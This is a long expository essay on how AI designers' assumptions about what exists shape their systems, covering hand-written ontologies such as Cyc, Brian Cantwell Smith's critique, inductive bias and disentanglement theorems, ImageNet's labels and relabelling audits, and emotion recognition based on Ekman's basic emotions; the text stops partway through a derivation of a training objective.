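# How AI designers' assumptions about what exists shape what their systems represent

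## What an assumed ontology is and where it enters an AI system

In philosophy, ontology is the study of what kinds of things exist, what properties they have and how they relate to one another. Computer scientists borrowed the word to mean an account of these things that a program can use. A program that sorts photographs needs a list of the things a photograph can show, and a program that forecasts the weather needs a set of quantities that describe the atmosphere. Designers choose the list and the quantities, or take them from an older data set without much thought, and this limits what the program can output. The *assumed ontology* of an AI system is the set of kinds, properties and relations that its designers assumed, whether or not anyone wrote them down.

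### Ontologies written by hand

The computing sense of "ontology" owes a lot to Thomas Gruber, who worked at Stanford on getting separately built programs to share what they stored. Gruber (1993), in *Toward Principles for the Design of Ontologies Used for Knowledge Sharing*, defined an ontology as an explicit specification of a "conceptualization", meaning the objects, concepts and relations that somebody assumes to exist in some area of interest. Gruber argued that every knowledge base rests on a conceptualization, whether explicit or implicit, and that for an AI system "what 'exists' is that which can be represented". This is a deliberately deflated notion of existence, in which a thing the program has no term for plays no part in what the program computes.

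One of Gruber's worked examples shows how easily a programming choice can become a claim about the world. A first attempt defines a physical quantity, such as three metres, as a magnitude, stored as a double-precision floating-point number, paired with a unit from the set metre, second, kilogram, ampere, kelvin, mole, candela. But the floating-point requirement concerns how computers store numbers and has nothing to do with lengths (Gruber calls this *encoding bias*), and the closed list of units excludes feet. Taken literally, the definition also excludes speeds, since no unit on the list measures one, so 80 kilometres per hour is not a physical quantity. Gruber fixed this by making magnitudes and units open classes that other people could extend, following the general advice that an ontology should make as few claims about the world as its purpose allows.

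The largest attempt to write down an ontology of everyday life had by then been running for nine years. Douglas Lenat began Cyc in 1984 to give a computer common sense, one rule of formal logic at a time. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, describe where the rules came from. Cyc's staff went through random pieces of text, looking for places where the writer had relied on the reader to know something. In one such sentence somebody leads a horse into a barn "while its head was still wet". Readers take the wet thing to be the horse; change "head" to "roof" and it becomes the barn. So the ontologist writes down that horses have heads, that barns have roofs and that barns do not have heads, generalizes as far as seems safe (animals have heads), and then adds that a thing with a head has only one, that two horses never share a head and that a horse keeps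 the same head for life. In logical notation a rule of this kind, "people love their children", looks like this:

$$(\forall x)(\forall y)\,\big((\text{is-a}(x,\text{Person}) \wedge \text{parent}(x,y)) \Rightarrow \text{loves}(x,y)\big)$$

All such rules hold only by default, since some creatures are born with two heads and the mythical Cerberus has several. Harder subjects need finer distinctions. According to an essay in the London Review of Books, to represent Martin Luther burning a papal bull, Cyc's ontologists had to separate a social event, which Luther's followers attended, from a combustion event, which destroyed a document and, in another sense, some papal authority.

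Cyc contains tens of millions of assertions, took about 2,000 person-years to build, and can print every step of its reasoning. In *Cyc*, a 2025 obituary for the project, Liu put its cost at 200 million dollars and found no evidence of general intelligence.

### Objects as an achievement

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher of computing at the University of Toronto who died in 2025, thought that this style of AI had gone wrong before anyone wrote the first rule. In his account, early AI researchers assumed that the world consists of "discrete, well-defined, mesoscale objects exemplifying properties and standing in unambiguous relations" (mesoscale means roughly the size of horses and barns), but most of the world is not like that. The quotation is from his 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, as quoted in Keer (2022), *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again*.

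His best illustration compares a map of Georgian Bay in Ontario with an aerial photograph of the same water. On the map, every island has an outline, so anyone can count them. The photograph also shows the rock below the surface, which makes it hard to tell where an island stops, whether a ledge that barely clears the water counts as one, or how many islands there are. The number depends on how much detail the counter includes, not on a missing fact. Logic works well on the map, but the hard part is getting from the photograph to the map, and early AI started with the world already divided into distinct objects.

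Smith calls drawing the map *registration*, which means finding the world intelligible by dividing it into objects, properties and relations. *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes his line that taking the world to consist of objects is "an achievement of intelligence, not a premise on top of which intelligence ...". Hauser explains in a review of *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* that the programs of the 1970s and 1980s only worked with registrations that people had already made. A program might therefore suggest boiling an infected kidney, because no rule covered what boiling water does to the patient.

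Neural networks that start from pixels do better in this respect because nobody gives them a list of objects as input, and Smith credited them for it. But he objected that when engineers reduce everything such a network has computed to a single output, such as a tag or a credit score, they bring back the map's sharp boundaries just when someone acts on the result. Language models are a harder case, which a book from 2019 could say little about. Mitchell points out that people did the registering before the training began, so the islands, horses and papal authority in the training text are already divided up in words.

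Smith built a larger thesis on this. He used *reckoning* to mean calculation over representations by a system that cannot hold them accountable to the world. *Judgment* is thought that can do so, and that also cares about getting things right. Suppose someone tells a computer to copy a file to the USB stick in slot A, and a trickster swaps the stick just before the copying starts. The computer copies the file to the wrong stick and cannot tell the two situations apart, because it has only the description "whatever is in slot A". Smith concluded that no existing or proposed kind of AI would lead to genuine intelligence. That forecast is hard to test. Mitchell, who shares it, counts winning gold medals in mathematics, writing complex code and predicting protein structures as reckoning, and it is unclear what feat would not count. Keer, a sympathetic reader, could not tell when Smith was sketching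 a specific mechanism and when he was leaving room for a future theory. The argument about objects does not depend on the forecast, because someone who believes that machines reason superbly can still ask who chose the objects they represent.

Smith's *On the Origin of Objects* (1996), as quoted in Toribio's *Extruding Intentionality from the Metaphysical Flux* (1999), defines an *inscription error* as writing a set of ontological assumptions into a computational system and then reading those assumptions or their consequences back off the system as if they were an independent discovery. Toribio's example is AM, a program that Lenat wrote before Cyc. (Toribio calls it a theorem prover, which is not quite right.) According to Lenat's *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics*, AM started from elementary concepts of set theory and used 250 rules of thumb to define and study new concepts. In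 an hour it rediscovered the natural numbers, arithmetic and the fact that every whole number factors into primes in only one way.

The programming language Lisp helped AM do mathematics, though AM appeared to start from almost nothing. AM's concepts were short pieces of Lisp code, and Lisp's inventor had built the language on ideas from the foundations of mathematics, so a small change to the code had a good chance of yielding another sensible piece of mathematics. Progress was much slower when Lenat used the same method to discover new rules of thumb, where Lisp offered no such help. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and Brown asked "where the meaning really resides" in such discoveries and gave the choice of representation a crucial role.

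Toribio's main criticism is that Smith breaks his own rule of assuming nothing in advance when he explains how objects emerge. Smith had partly allowed for this, writing that anyone whose theory must start from some category should be prepared to say "where one bought it; how much one paid". For people who build AI systems, accounting for their starting categories in this way is probably more useful than trying to start without any.

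### Writing the ontology down anyway

In *Making AI Meaningful Again*, Landgrebe and Barry Smith, a philosopher at Buffalo, draw the opposite lesson (2019). They note that infants track solid objects long before they learn grammar, and that learning a language seems to require a prior grasp of distinctions such as that between objects and processes. They argue that a machine without such categories is at a disadvantage, and that the remedy is to supply them explicitly, in logic. Their system uses statistical models to correct and parse a text, such as a customer's letter to an insurer. It then translates the result into logical formulas and draws inferences from them using an ontology of the business. Basic Formal Ontology provides a set of very general categories, such as object, property and process, above the specialized ontologies. Some 300 projects share it so that their data fit together.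 The system works only in narrow domains, and a person takes over the case when an inference runs for too long.

Language models now routinely work out what "it" refers to in "The cat caught the mouse because it was slow". Landgrebe and Smith held that neural networks could not do this, since it takes knowledge of predators, prey and speed, but the models learned it from text, with no hand-written ontology. The argument that hand-written ontologies are easier to inspect still holds. One standard medical vocabulary classifies arteries under soft tissue, so an aortic aneurysm counts as a disorder of soft tissue, as the essay in the London Review of Books reports. No doctor would put it that way, but a doctor who notices the oddity can trace it to one line and dispute it. If a network had learned the same assumption from its training data, there would be no such line to find.

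### Four ways in

Most AI systems have no written ontology, and their assumptions come in through the labels, the architecture, the training objective and the evaluation.

Labels are the easiest to see. To build the first spam filters, Landgrebe and Smith recount, developers collected millions of emails together with their recipients' verdicts, spam or valid. That label set has two members. A newsletter that somebody signed up for and has since come to hate must go into one box or the other, and the filter learns whichever box annoyed people tend to choose. No amount of training will make it report "wanted once, not any more". (ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, raises the same issue with thousands of nouns.)

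Architecture, the arrangement of computations inside a model, also carries assumptions, though less openly. When the data fit several patterns, any learning method favours some over others, a preference called its *inductive bias*. A convolutional network, for years the standard design for images, slides the same small filter across the whole picture. This design assumes that neighbouring pixels are related and that a feature such as an edge can be recognised the same way anywhere in the picture. These assumptions suit photographs but not a spreadsheet whose columns are in arbitrary order. *The Metaphysics We Train* (Shakeri, 2026) cites work by Kamb and Ganguli on convolutional image generators, which assemble new pictures from small patches that agree with their neighbours. Such a generator can produce trousers with realistic seams and hems but three legs, because its design favours local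 agreement and has no comparable preference for whole garments.

Shakeri's broader aim is to interpret such choices through Martin Heidegger, who held that modern science first sets a framework for what can count as a phenomenon and only then measures anything. Newton had to treat nature as a manifold of space and time under mathematical law before he could measure a gravitational force. On this reading, an inductive bias is an ontological commitment, but an unusual one. Physicists could read Newton's assumptions and dispute them, whereas a network's "theory" forms during training and is never stated. Shakeri offers the parallel as an interpretation and does not claim that networks literally have the structures Heidegger described. It is helpful as an interpretation, but it blurs the distinction between the architecture, label set and objective, which anyone can read in the code, and what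 training makes of them, which is hard to read. Shakeri also calls artificial general intelligence a category error, arguing that machines have no mortality and no care, but this argument goes well beyond inductive bias.

The training objective is the quantity that training pushes a model to improve, and a badly chosen one can produce answers that match nothing in the world. Shakeri's example is squared error. Suppose half of a café's customers arrive at about 8 in the morning and half at about 6 in the evening, and a model must predict a single arrival time $c$, with the square of its error as the penalty. For an arrival time $Y$, the expected penalty is

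$$E[(Y-c)^2] = \mathrm{Var}(Y) + (E[Y]-c)^2$$

The first term does not depend on the guess, so the best guess is the mean, 1 p.m., when the café is empty. A guess of 1 p.m. is always about five hours off, for a penalty of 25. A guess of 8 a.m. is right half the time and ten hours off the other half, for an average penalty of 50. Squared error therefore gives 1 p.m. half the penalty of 8 a.m., even though 1 p.m. is never right. Engineers can address this with models that predict several peaks at once, among other methods, but someone then has to decide how many peaks to allow.

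Assumptions in evaluation tend to go unnoticed because people treat a test score as a plain fact about the model. BLEU, long the usual score for machine translation, runs from 0 to 100 and measures how closely a machine's output matches human reference translations. Most sentences have several good translations, and a good one that differs from the references loses points. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge this, but they still read the scores of the first Transformer (the network design behind today's language models), 28.4 for English to German and 41.8 for English to French, as signs of shallowness, because they say an average bilingual speaker would reach 75 to 85. In the 2002 paper that introduced BLEU, however, a human translator of news stories scored about 35 against four reference translations and about 26 against two. The languages and texts differed, so the figures are not directly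 comparable, but 75 was clearly the wrong standard.

### Why the data cannot decide

It is tempting to drop the assumptions and let the data settle everything. Learning theory rules that out, at least in its pure form.

The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert proved in the 1990s, holds that all learning methods do equally well on unseen cases when their performance is averaged over every way the world could be. Suppose there are eight possible inputs, each labelled yes or no, and the learner has seen the labels of five. The other three can be labelled in $2^3 = 8$ ways, all of which fit the five known cases. Whatever the learner guesses, it gets an average of one and a half of the three right across those eight possibilities, the same as random guessing. A method can do better than chance only by favouring some of the eight in advance, and this preference is called an inductive bias.

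The theorem averages over every conceivable world, and nearly all of those are pure noise. Ours has a good deal of regularity, so the theorem does not imply that all methods are equally good in practice. A very broad preference, such as one for simple patterns, might be enough across a wide range of problems, and some researchers expect large models to converge on much the same picture whatever their designers assumed. The theorem is compatible with both possibilities and rules out only learning with no preference at all.

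A 2019 theorem by Francesco Locatello and colleagues is closer to ontology, because it concerns which factors a model finds as well as how well it predicts. They proved that unlabelled pictures alone, however many, cannot guarantee what researchers had hoped for: a model that separates out the things that vary in the pictures, such as an object's size, colour and position. If independent factors generated the data, infinitely many other sets of independent factors, each a thorough mixture of the originals, could have generated exactly the same data.

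Two dimensions are enough to see why. Let each picture show a dot, and let two numbers determine it, $z_1$ for size and $z_2$ for brightness, each drawn independently from the standard bell curve. Plot thousands of dots with size on one axis and brightness on the other, and they form a round cloud, densest in the middle. Its density is

$$p(z_1,z_2) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\,e^{-(z_1^2+z_2^2)/2}$$

which depends only on the distance from the centre. Turn the cloud by any angle and it looks the same. Now turn the axes by 45 degrees, to get two new coordinates:

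$$u_1 = \frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

$u_1$ runs from small and dim to large and bright, and $u_2$ from small and bright to large and dim. Each follows the same bell curve as size and brightness. Their covariance is $(\mathrm{Var}(z_1)-\mathrm{Var}(z_2))/2 = 0$, and for jointly Gaussian variables zero covariance means independence. So a model that describes dots by $u_1$ and $u_2$ can produce the same pictures, with the same frequencies, as one that uses size and brightness. People find size and brightness the natural axes, but the pictures give a model no reason to prefer them, however many it is trained on.

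The Gaussian cloud is a special case, because rotating other distributions can change them. Turning a square cloud, for example, moves its corners. The theorem covers those distributions too, because it allows curved transformations as well as rotations. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven data sets. Whether a model's factors matched the human ones seemed to depend more on the random starting point and the tuning than on the choice of method. Something extra has to single out one set of axes: a few labels, pairs of pictures known to differ in a single respect, or an architecture that happens to favour that set.

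### Probes, and two questions about any output

The choice of axes starts to matter when someone looks inside a model to find out what it represents. Researchers usually do this with a *probe*, a small model trained to read a chosen quantity from another model's internal activity. They run the large model, without altering it, on many inputs for which the quantity is already known, and record the activity $h$ at some layer. They then fit a simple formula, often just a weighted sum $\hat{y} = w \cdot h + b$, to some of the recordings and test it on the rest. If the formula accurately predicts the size of the dots, the activity contains that information in an easily readable form.

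A probe can read size accurately even if size is not one of the model's own factors. In the rotated description, size equals $(u_1+u_2)/\sqrt{2}$, which is itself a weighted sum, so the probe works just as well on a model built around $u_1$ and $u_2$. Because the probe recovers the axis that the researcher chose, it would be an inscription error in Smith's sense to conclude from this alone that the model divides dots into size and brightness. To show that the model uses the information, researchers also have to intervene by changing the activity along the direction the probe found and checking whether the output changes to match. A flexible enough probe can learn the task by itself, which is why John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed in 2019 to train each probe a second time on random labels and compare the scores. A probe's failure is also ambiguous, since the quantity may be present in a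 form that no weighted sum can recover.

An AI system's output can be reliable, in the sense that it keeps passing its users' tests on new cases, without representing the thing its label names. A spam filter may predict almost perfectly which messages people will mark as spam. Its accuracy cannot show whether those messages are spam in the sense of bulk mail that nobody asked for, because both the training labels and the test came from people marking messages as spam. The café's problem is easier to fix. Its model's output of 1 p.m. is wrong for every customer as a predicted arrival time but exactly right as the average of the arrival times, so only the output's name has to change.

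## ImageNet: a list of nouns as a list of what can be seen

ImageNet is a collection of 14,197,122 photographs sorted under 21,841 nouns. Jia Deng, Fei-Fei Li and colleagues released the first version in 2009, and Li later called it an "attempt to map the entire world of objects". For most of the following decade, researchers measured progress in computer vision by how often a program reproduced ImageNet's labels.

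ImageNet's nouns came from WordNet, an electronic dictionary that George Miller's group at Princeton began in the 1980s. WordNet groups English nouns into sets of synonyms, one set per meaning, and arranges the sets in a tree by the relation "is a" (a whippet is a dog, and a dog is an animal). ImageNet's makers set out to attach several hundred pictures to each noun, although nobody had designed WordNet to list what a camera can record.

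According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), the team found pictures for each noun by querying several image search engines, sometimes adding the parent word ("whippet dog") or translating the query into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch or Italian. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) reports that only about one result in ten showed the right thing, so people had to remove the rest. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays for small online tasks, saw a grid of candidate pictures with one noun, its definition and a link to Wikipedia. They clicked every picture that contained the thing, whatever else it showed. A picture was included once enough workers agreed, and harder nouns needed more votes (perhaps five for a Burmese cat, fewer for a cat). Each picture's label came from the search query, and workers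 could accept or reject it but not suggest another.

A yearly contest from 2010 to 2017 used 1,000 of the nouns and about 1.2 million training pictures. Each picture had exactly one correct label. The organizers chose the nouns so that none named a category that included another, so a list with "whippet" could not also include "dog". In 2012 they swapped in 90 dog breeds to test fine distinctions, bringing the total to 120. The same list had three kinds of person, which were scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player.

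Under this design, the world consists of things that nouns name, each picture has one subject, and every noun has a look that pictures can show. A sleeping dog and a dog chasing a ball get the same label, because no class stands for sleeping or chasing. The organizers knew that many pictures had more than one subject, but labelling every object in over a million photographs would have cost too much, so they labelled one object per picture and made the scoring lenient.

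### Scoring one photograph

For each picture $i$ with label $C_i$, a program could submit five guesses, $c_{i1}$ to $c_{i5}$. Its error was the share of pictures for which none of the five matched:

$$\text{top-5 error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{j}\, d(c_{ij}, C_i)$$

Here $d$ is 0 for a match and 1 otherwise. If a picture labelled "strawberry" also shows an apple, a program has no basis for choosing which one to name, but with five guesses it can name both. The stricter top-1 error counts only the most confident guess.

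A newer rule accepts any label that fits. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled all 50,000 pictures in the validation set, which researchers use to compare models. They count a model's first guess $p_i$ as correct if it belongs to $L_i^*$, the set of all valid labels for the picture, synonyms included:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{|I\setminus N|}\sum_{i\in I\setminus N}\,[\,p_i\in L_i^*\,]$$

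In this formula, $I$ is the set of pictures, $N$ is the set of pictures that show nothing on the list, and the bracket is 1 when the statement inside it is true. One photograph was originally labeled "computer mouse". Its new labels are computer mouse, space bar, desk, sweatshirt, computer keyboard, cellular telephone, T-shirt and window shade. Three imaginary programs would score as follows.

| Program | Five guesses, most confident first | Top-1 | Top-5 | Multi-label |
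|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | desk, keyboard, mouse, telephone, window shade | wrong | right | right |
| B | keyboard, desk, space bar, telephone, T-shirt | wrong | wrong | right |
| C | teapot, mouse, strawberry, whippet, pier | wrong | right | wrong |

Program B names five things that are in the picture and fails under the contest's rule, while program C passes with one good guess and four absurd ones. Under the multi-label rule, B passes and C fails. But this rule is also lenient, since a program that answers "window shade" gets full marks without detecting the mouse. Volkov and colleagues therefore also cut the pictures into pieces that each show a single labelled object. EVA-02, which scored highest on whole pictures, fell from 91.4% to 77.8% on the pieces.

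### What the relabelling found

The first large audits date from 2020. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) examined 10,000 validation pictures, ten from each class. They collected about 14 possible labels per picture from the original label and the predictions of ten models. Workers reduced these to a handful by answering ImageNet's original question, "does this picture contain an X?". A new group of workers then saw the remaining labels side by side and chose one for each object and one for the main object. These workers found objects from at least two classes in 2,156 of the pictures, and in 650 of those, most of them chose a main object other than the one in ImageNet's label.

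Part of the trouble was the old question, which asked workers about one label at a time. When asked this way, workers accepted some other label at least as often as the original for nearly 40% of the pictures. A worker can reasonably say that a picture contains a quill if they don't know that "feather boa" is also on the list. This probably explains why estimates of ImageNet's accuracy differ so much. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test pictures and found five errors, an accuracy of 99.7%. Volkov's team judged about 12% of the validation labels incorrect, including the 3.8% of pictures that show nothing on the list. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset*, from 2024, mentions an error estimate of about 20%.

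*Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) covered the whole validation set. The team kept the original label wherever the predictions of six models all matched it, and sent the other 24,889 pictures to human workers. Five workers did each task, and they saw up to eight candidate labels at once. This produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 pictures, and the team dropped the 3,163 pictures that ended up with none. About 29% of the re-examined pictures had several objects, or an object with two names on the list (ImageNet has separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses"). Against the new labels, the original ones scored 90.02% and the best single model scored 90.55%. By this measure, the model described the pictures slightly more accurately than the original labels did, though the candidate labels came partly from models, which may have tilted the comparison in their favour.

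Some of the models' skill at matching ImageNet's labels had little to do with seeing. Photographs of desktop computers usually also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, so a model that recognised everything and named one valid object at random would match the original label about 30% of the time. Two leading models matched it 71.1% of the time. A habit of naming the main object doesn't fully explain this, because Tsipras and colleagues found that the models also matched the original label far more often than chance in the 650 pictures where workers had picked a different main object. One such label is "pickelhaube", the spiked Prussian helmet. Workers mostly chose "military uniform" as the main object, but models answered "pickelhaube", probably because uniforms are common in pictures with that label and the helmets are rare in pictures labelled "military uniform". The models had learned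 a real regularity, but it partly reflected the search terms used to collect the pictures.

The share of pictures that contain several objects depends on who labels them. It is 14.9% by Beyer's labels, 21.6% by Tsipras's and 33.3% by Volkov's. Volkov's seven annotators first tried to mark every object they could find, down to socks and T-shirts a few dozen pixels wide, but gave up because the result depended on how hard each of them looked. They settled on marking what a person notices within five seconds. The same problem arises in Brian Cantwell Smith's example of counting the islands in Georgian Bay. The annotators also had to decide whether a toy gun is a gun and whether a face in a mirror is a face. Other questions had definite answers. One picture labelled "Saharan horned viper" showed a sidewinder, an American snake that looks almost the same, and the team confirmed this by tracing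 the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

### Nouns without a look

The contest's list had only three kinds of person, but the full ImageNet had 2,832. Yang and colleagues, who included Deng, Li and Russakovsky, reviewed them all. Twelve graduate students flagged 1,593, or 56%, as unsafe. Some were slurs. Others, such as "orphan" and "Zen Buddhist", are ordinary words that could offend when a program applies them to a stranger's photograph. The students flagged anything doubtful without grading how bad it was, so the count is cautious. They also came from one department, and another group would have flagged different categories.

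That left 1,239 categories. Crowd workers rated how easily each one brings a picture to mind, from 1 to 5, and only 158 averaged 4 or more. "Hobbyist" scored 1.20 and "bookworm" 3.77. The ratings imperfectly measure what a photograph can show. "Daughter" scored 5, though nothing visible distinguishes a daughter from any other girl or woman.

ImageNet has pictures for nouns like these because a search engine returns distinctive images for almost any query. A search for "Bahamian" brings up people in traditional costume, and a search for "mother" brings up women holding children. Workers who are shown such a picture and asked "is there a Bahamian here?" tend to click yes. The category then has a consistent look, which a model can learn.

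To see how well, the team trained a standard network on 143 of the unflagged categories. It was right 63.8% of the time on categories that workers found easy to picture and 53.0% on the rest, a weak relation (the correlation was 0.23). The revealing case is "ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times. The network got 89% of these right, because the pictures were largely of ancient artefacts, some with no person in them at all. It passed its test on new pictures reliably without needing any representation of ancient people. Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025), in *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, call the general habit "conceptual overfitting": developers force a complex concept to fit data that hardly represent it. (Labels for feelings invite the same suspicion.)

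### The museum of everything

In a Sesame Street book from 1974, Grover visits a museum that is supposed to hold everything in the whole wide world. He passes through the Carrot Room and the Tall Hall, then opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outdoors. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) think that AI researchers have built several benchmarks like this museum, including ImageNet.

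Raji and colleagues base their argument on construct validity, the question of whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. A score on one data set shows a general ability to recognise objects only if there is reason to believe that the data set represents all the cases it leaves out. A theory of vision might provide that reason, but ImageNet's classes did not come from a theory. In the contest's first year, the organizers drew them at random from the nouns ImageNet then covered and removed the obscure ones by hand. A longer list would not help, since it would still leave cases out. Raji and colleagues conclude that no data set can stand for general ability, though they accept that benchmarks are useful for well-defined tasks.

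The reply is that a narrow, shared test can help a field progress. Raji's own historical account supports this. In the 1980s, American speech recognition researchers began to use common data and scoring, and they could soon test ideas every hour instead of twice a year. ImageNet did something similar for vision. The winning top-5 error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 16.4% in 2012, when AlexNet, a convolutional network from Toronto, beat the next team by almost ten percentage points. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports 3.57% for 2015 and 2.25% for 2017, compared with about 5% for a trained human, who had to distinguish 120 breeds of dog.

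*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) recounts that dropout and batch normalization spread because they improved ImageNet scores. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, and batch normalization keeps the network's internal signals on a steady scale. *Academic competitions* (2023) makes a weaker causal claim, that the contest was a catalyst and test bed for such inventions. Many of these advances also worked elsewhere, and Beyer and colleagues point to progress in speech synthesis and the game of Go.

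This is a good defence of ImageNet, but it does not rebut Raji. The evidence that the methods were general came from speech and Go, which ImageNet does not test. The way of building and training networks carried over to those fields, but the list of nouns did not. ImageNet scores also became less informative as they rose. Among the weaker half of the models that Beyer's team compared, one extra point on the original labels went with 0.86 of a point on the corrected ones, compared with 0.51 among the stronger half.

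### Training without the list

The ImageNet classification contest ended in 2017, and the vision models that people build on in 2025 and 2026 mostly learn from far larger collections without a fixed list of classes. But vision researchers still test models on the old list, and top-1 accuracy on ImageNet is still the number they report most often.

One approach trains on pictures and the text that accompanied them on the web. OpenAI's CLIP introduced it on a large scale in 2021, and Google's SigLIP 2 is a recent descendant. One network turns a picture into a list of numbers, a second does the same for a text, and training makes the two lists similar when picture and text belong together. For a batch of $n$ pairs, where $s_{ij}$ is the scaled similarity of picture $i$ and text $j$, half of CLIP's training objective is to make this quantity small:

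$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{s_{ij}}}$$

The other half swaps the roles of pictures and texts. Captions aren't limited to a fixed list of words, so one can mention that the dog is asleep. But a weaker form of the assumption that each picture has one right answer remains, because the formula treats every other text in the batch as wrong for picture $i$. If the photograph of the computer mouse shares a batch with a picture captioned "a desk", training pushes that caption away from the photograph, even though the photograph contains a desk. SigLIP scores each pair separately but still counts this one as a mismatch.

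Self-supervised training on images uses no text. Meta's DINO models learn to give matching outputs for differently cropped and recoloured versions of the same picture. Multimodal chat models usually join an image network to a language model and answer in sentences.

There is some evidence that models not trained on ImageNet's labels repeat fewer of its mistakes. When scored against Volkov's corrected labels, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rose from 72.5% to 77.6%, while EVA-02, which was trained on ImageNet's labels, gained only 0.05 of a percentage point. On pictures that had a single valid label and were originally mislabelled, GPT-5.4 got 46.1% right and EVA-02 got 35.6%. EVA-02 was still well ahead over the whole set, at 91.4%, as expected of a model trained to choose among these 1,000 names.

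Such training may not escape human assumptions. In *Position*, a position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Lao (2026) argues that pictures without labels still carry human supervision. Somebody chose to take each photograph, usually with the object in the middle, and somebody else chose to include it in the data. An image search for "cup" returns mostly cups with the handle on the right. DINO's objective relies on such habits. Two crops of a centred tiger both show the tiger, but two crops of a street might show a bus and a shop window, which training then teaches the network to treat as the same thing.

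Lao supports this with a comparison of DINO models, whose accuracy rose with more object-centred pictures and dropped when the training data included more generic ones. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because accuracy was measured on ImageNet, where most pictures are also object-centred. A model that had learned more about streets would score little higher for it. The point about crops does not depend on this comparison.

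One objection is that all learning involves human choices, so "supervision" in this sense covers everything. Lao agrees that learning needs assumptions and answers that researchers should therefore state which ones they used. For example, flipping pictures left to right during training is harmless for most objects but very harmful for road signs. Lao replies to those who care only about performance that good results may not carry over to other kinds of image, such as microscope slides, which may have no main object. Lao also grants that some useful assumptions come more from physics than from photographers' choices. Things that move independently are usually separate objects, and a model can learn from that without anyone framing or naming them.

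*Position* (Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff, 2026), from the same conference, makes the broader claim that people construct every "ground truth", the set of answers that a project treats as correct. In one example, a model that sorted the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain was 74% accurate. When its developers regrouped the same pixels into five coarser classes and retrained it, it was 92% accurate. Which set of classes is right depends on what the map is for, such as choosing a landing site for a rover.

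Högberg and colleagues accept that more data, or more kinds of data, may improve performance across settings, but deny that it removes such choices. That seems right for image-text training. Millions of captions use a much wider vocabulary than 1,000 nouns, but they still record what people thought worth photographing and mentioning. Choosing the categories does not, however, decide which one an object belongs to. People chose to sort snakes by species and could have sorted them by length, but given species, the snake from Utah was a sidewinder whatever its label said.

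Yongquan Yang's *Negative Ontology of True Target for Machine Learning* (2026) goes further, proposing that developers assume no true answer exists as "a universally accessible object". They would train and test a model on several answers, each admittedly inaccurate, instead of one authoritative answer. Yang's real-world trial was to mark bicycle lanes in street photographs, with the researchers treating themselves as people who could not identify one. This looks more like not knowing the true answer than there being none, since a city's traffic department could say where its lanes are. Using several answers makes more sense for the photograph of the computer mouse, although all eight of its labels are accurate.

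## Emotion recognition: a fixed set of emotions read from the face

Volkov's team could find out which snake was in a photograph by tracing the picture to a biologist. If a photograph shows a scowling woman, only she could have said whether she was angry. Developers of emotion recognition systems have mostly asked strangers to look at the face in a photograph and choose a word from a list. The list usually has six to eight words and comes from a theory in psychology.

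The American psychologist Paul Ekman held that people everywhere share a small set of basic emotions, each with its own evolved facial expression. Ekman's standard six are anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, though *Representations of facial expressions since Darwin* notes that some versions have seven. The idea that particular expressions go with particular emotions is older. According to *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), Darwin stipulated the pairings rather than discovering them, drawing on another scientist's photographs and an anatomist's sketches.

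Ekman looked for evidence among the Fore people of Papua New Guinea. Researchers read them short stories and asked them to show the face they would make in each. American students then watched recordings of nine of the Fore and picked one of six emotion words for each face. They chose the intended word 73% of the time for happiness, 68% for sadness, 51% for anger and 46% for disgust. For surprise (27%) and fear (18%) they did no better than chance.

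In 1978 Ekman and Wallace Friesen published the Facial Action Coding System, which describes any expression as a combination of numbered muscle movements. Number 4 lowers the brows and number 12 pulls up the corners of the lips. The system doesn't link these movements to feelings, but basic emotion theory assigns combinations of them to emotions. Anger is 4 + 5 + 7 + 23 (lowered brows, raised upper eyelids, tense lids, tight lips), and happiness is 6 + 12.

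This suited engineers because a classifier needs a fixed set of labels, and the theory supplied a short list of emotions, each with a facial expression said to be the same all over the world. FER-2013, a popular data set of faces from Google image searches, has the six emotions plus "neutral". AffectNet, from 2017, adds contempt. Microsoft sold a service that scored faces on the same eight labels, and its website described these emotions as "cross-culturally and universally communicated with particular facial expressions". Microsoft withdrew the emotion scores in 2022. Interest in the idea continues. The Irish Times' *Workplace mood-monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (2026) found Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Meta among the companies whose patents concern workers' emotions.

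### From a photograph to a dashboard

AffectNet collected faces by entering 1,250 emotion-related phrases into three search engines. A search for a phrase like "furious woman" might have returned a photograph of a woman with lowered brows and tight lips. As with ImageNet's "Bahamian", such a search favours pictures that fit a stereotype, including stock photographs of models pretending to be furious.

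An annotator then looks at the picture, without seeing what happened before or after, and chooses "anger". Two people labelled each of 36,000 AffectNet pictures, and they agreed about 61% of the time. But most pictures had only one annotator, and the data set records one emotion for each picture.

Next, a network learns to predict the label. Suppose that annotators choose "anger" for a share $a$ of the faces that look like this one, and that the network gives "anger" a probability $q$. The usual training objective makes the following quantity as small as possible:

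$$-a\log q-(1-a)\log(1-q)$$

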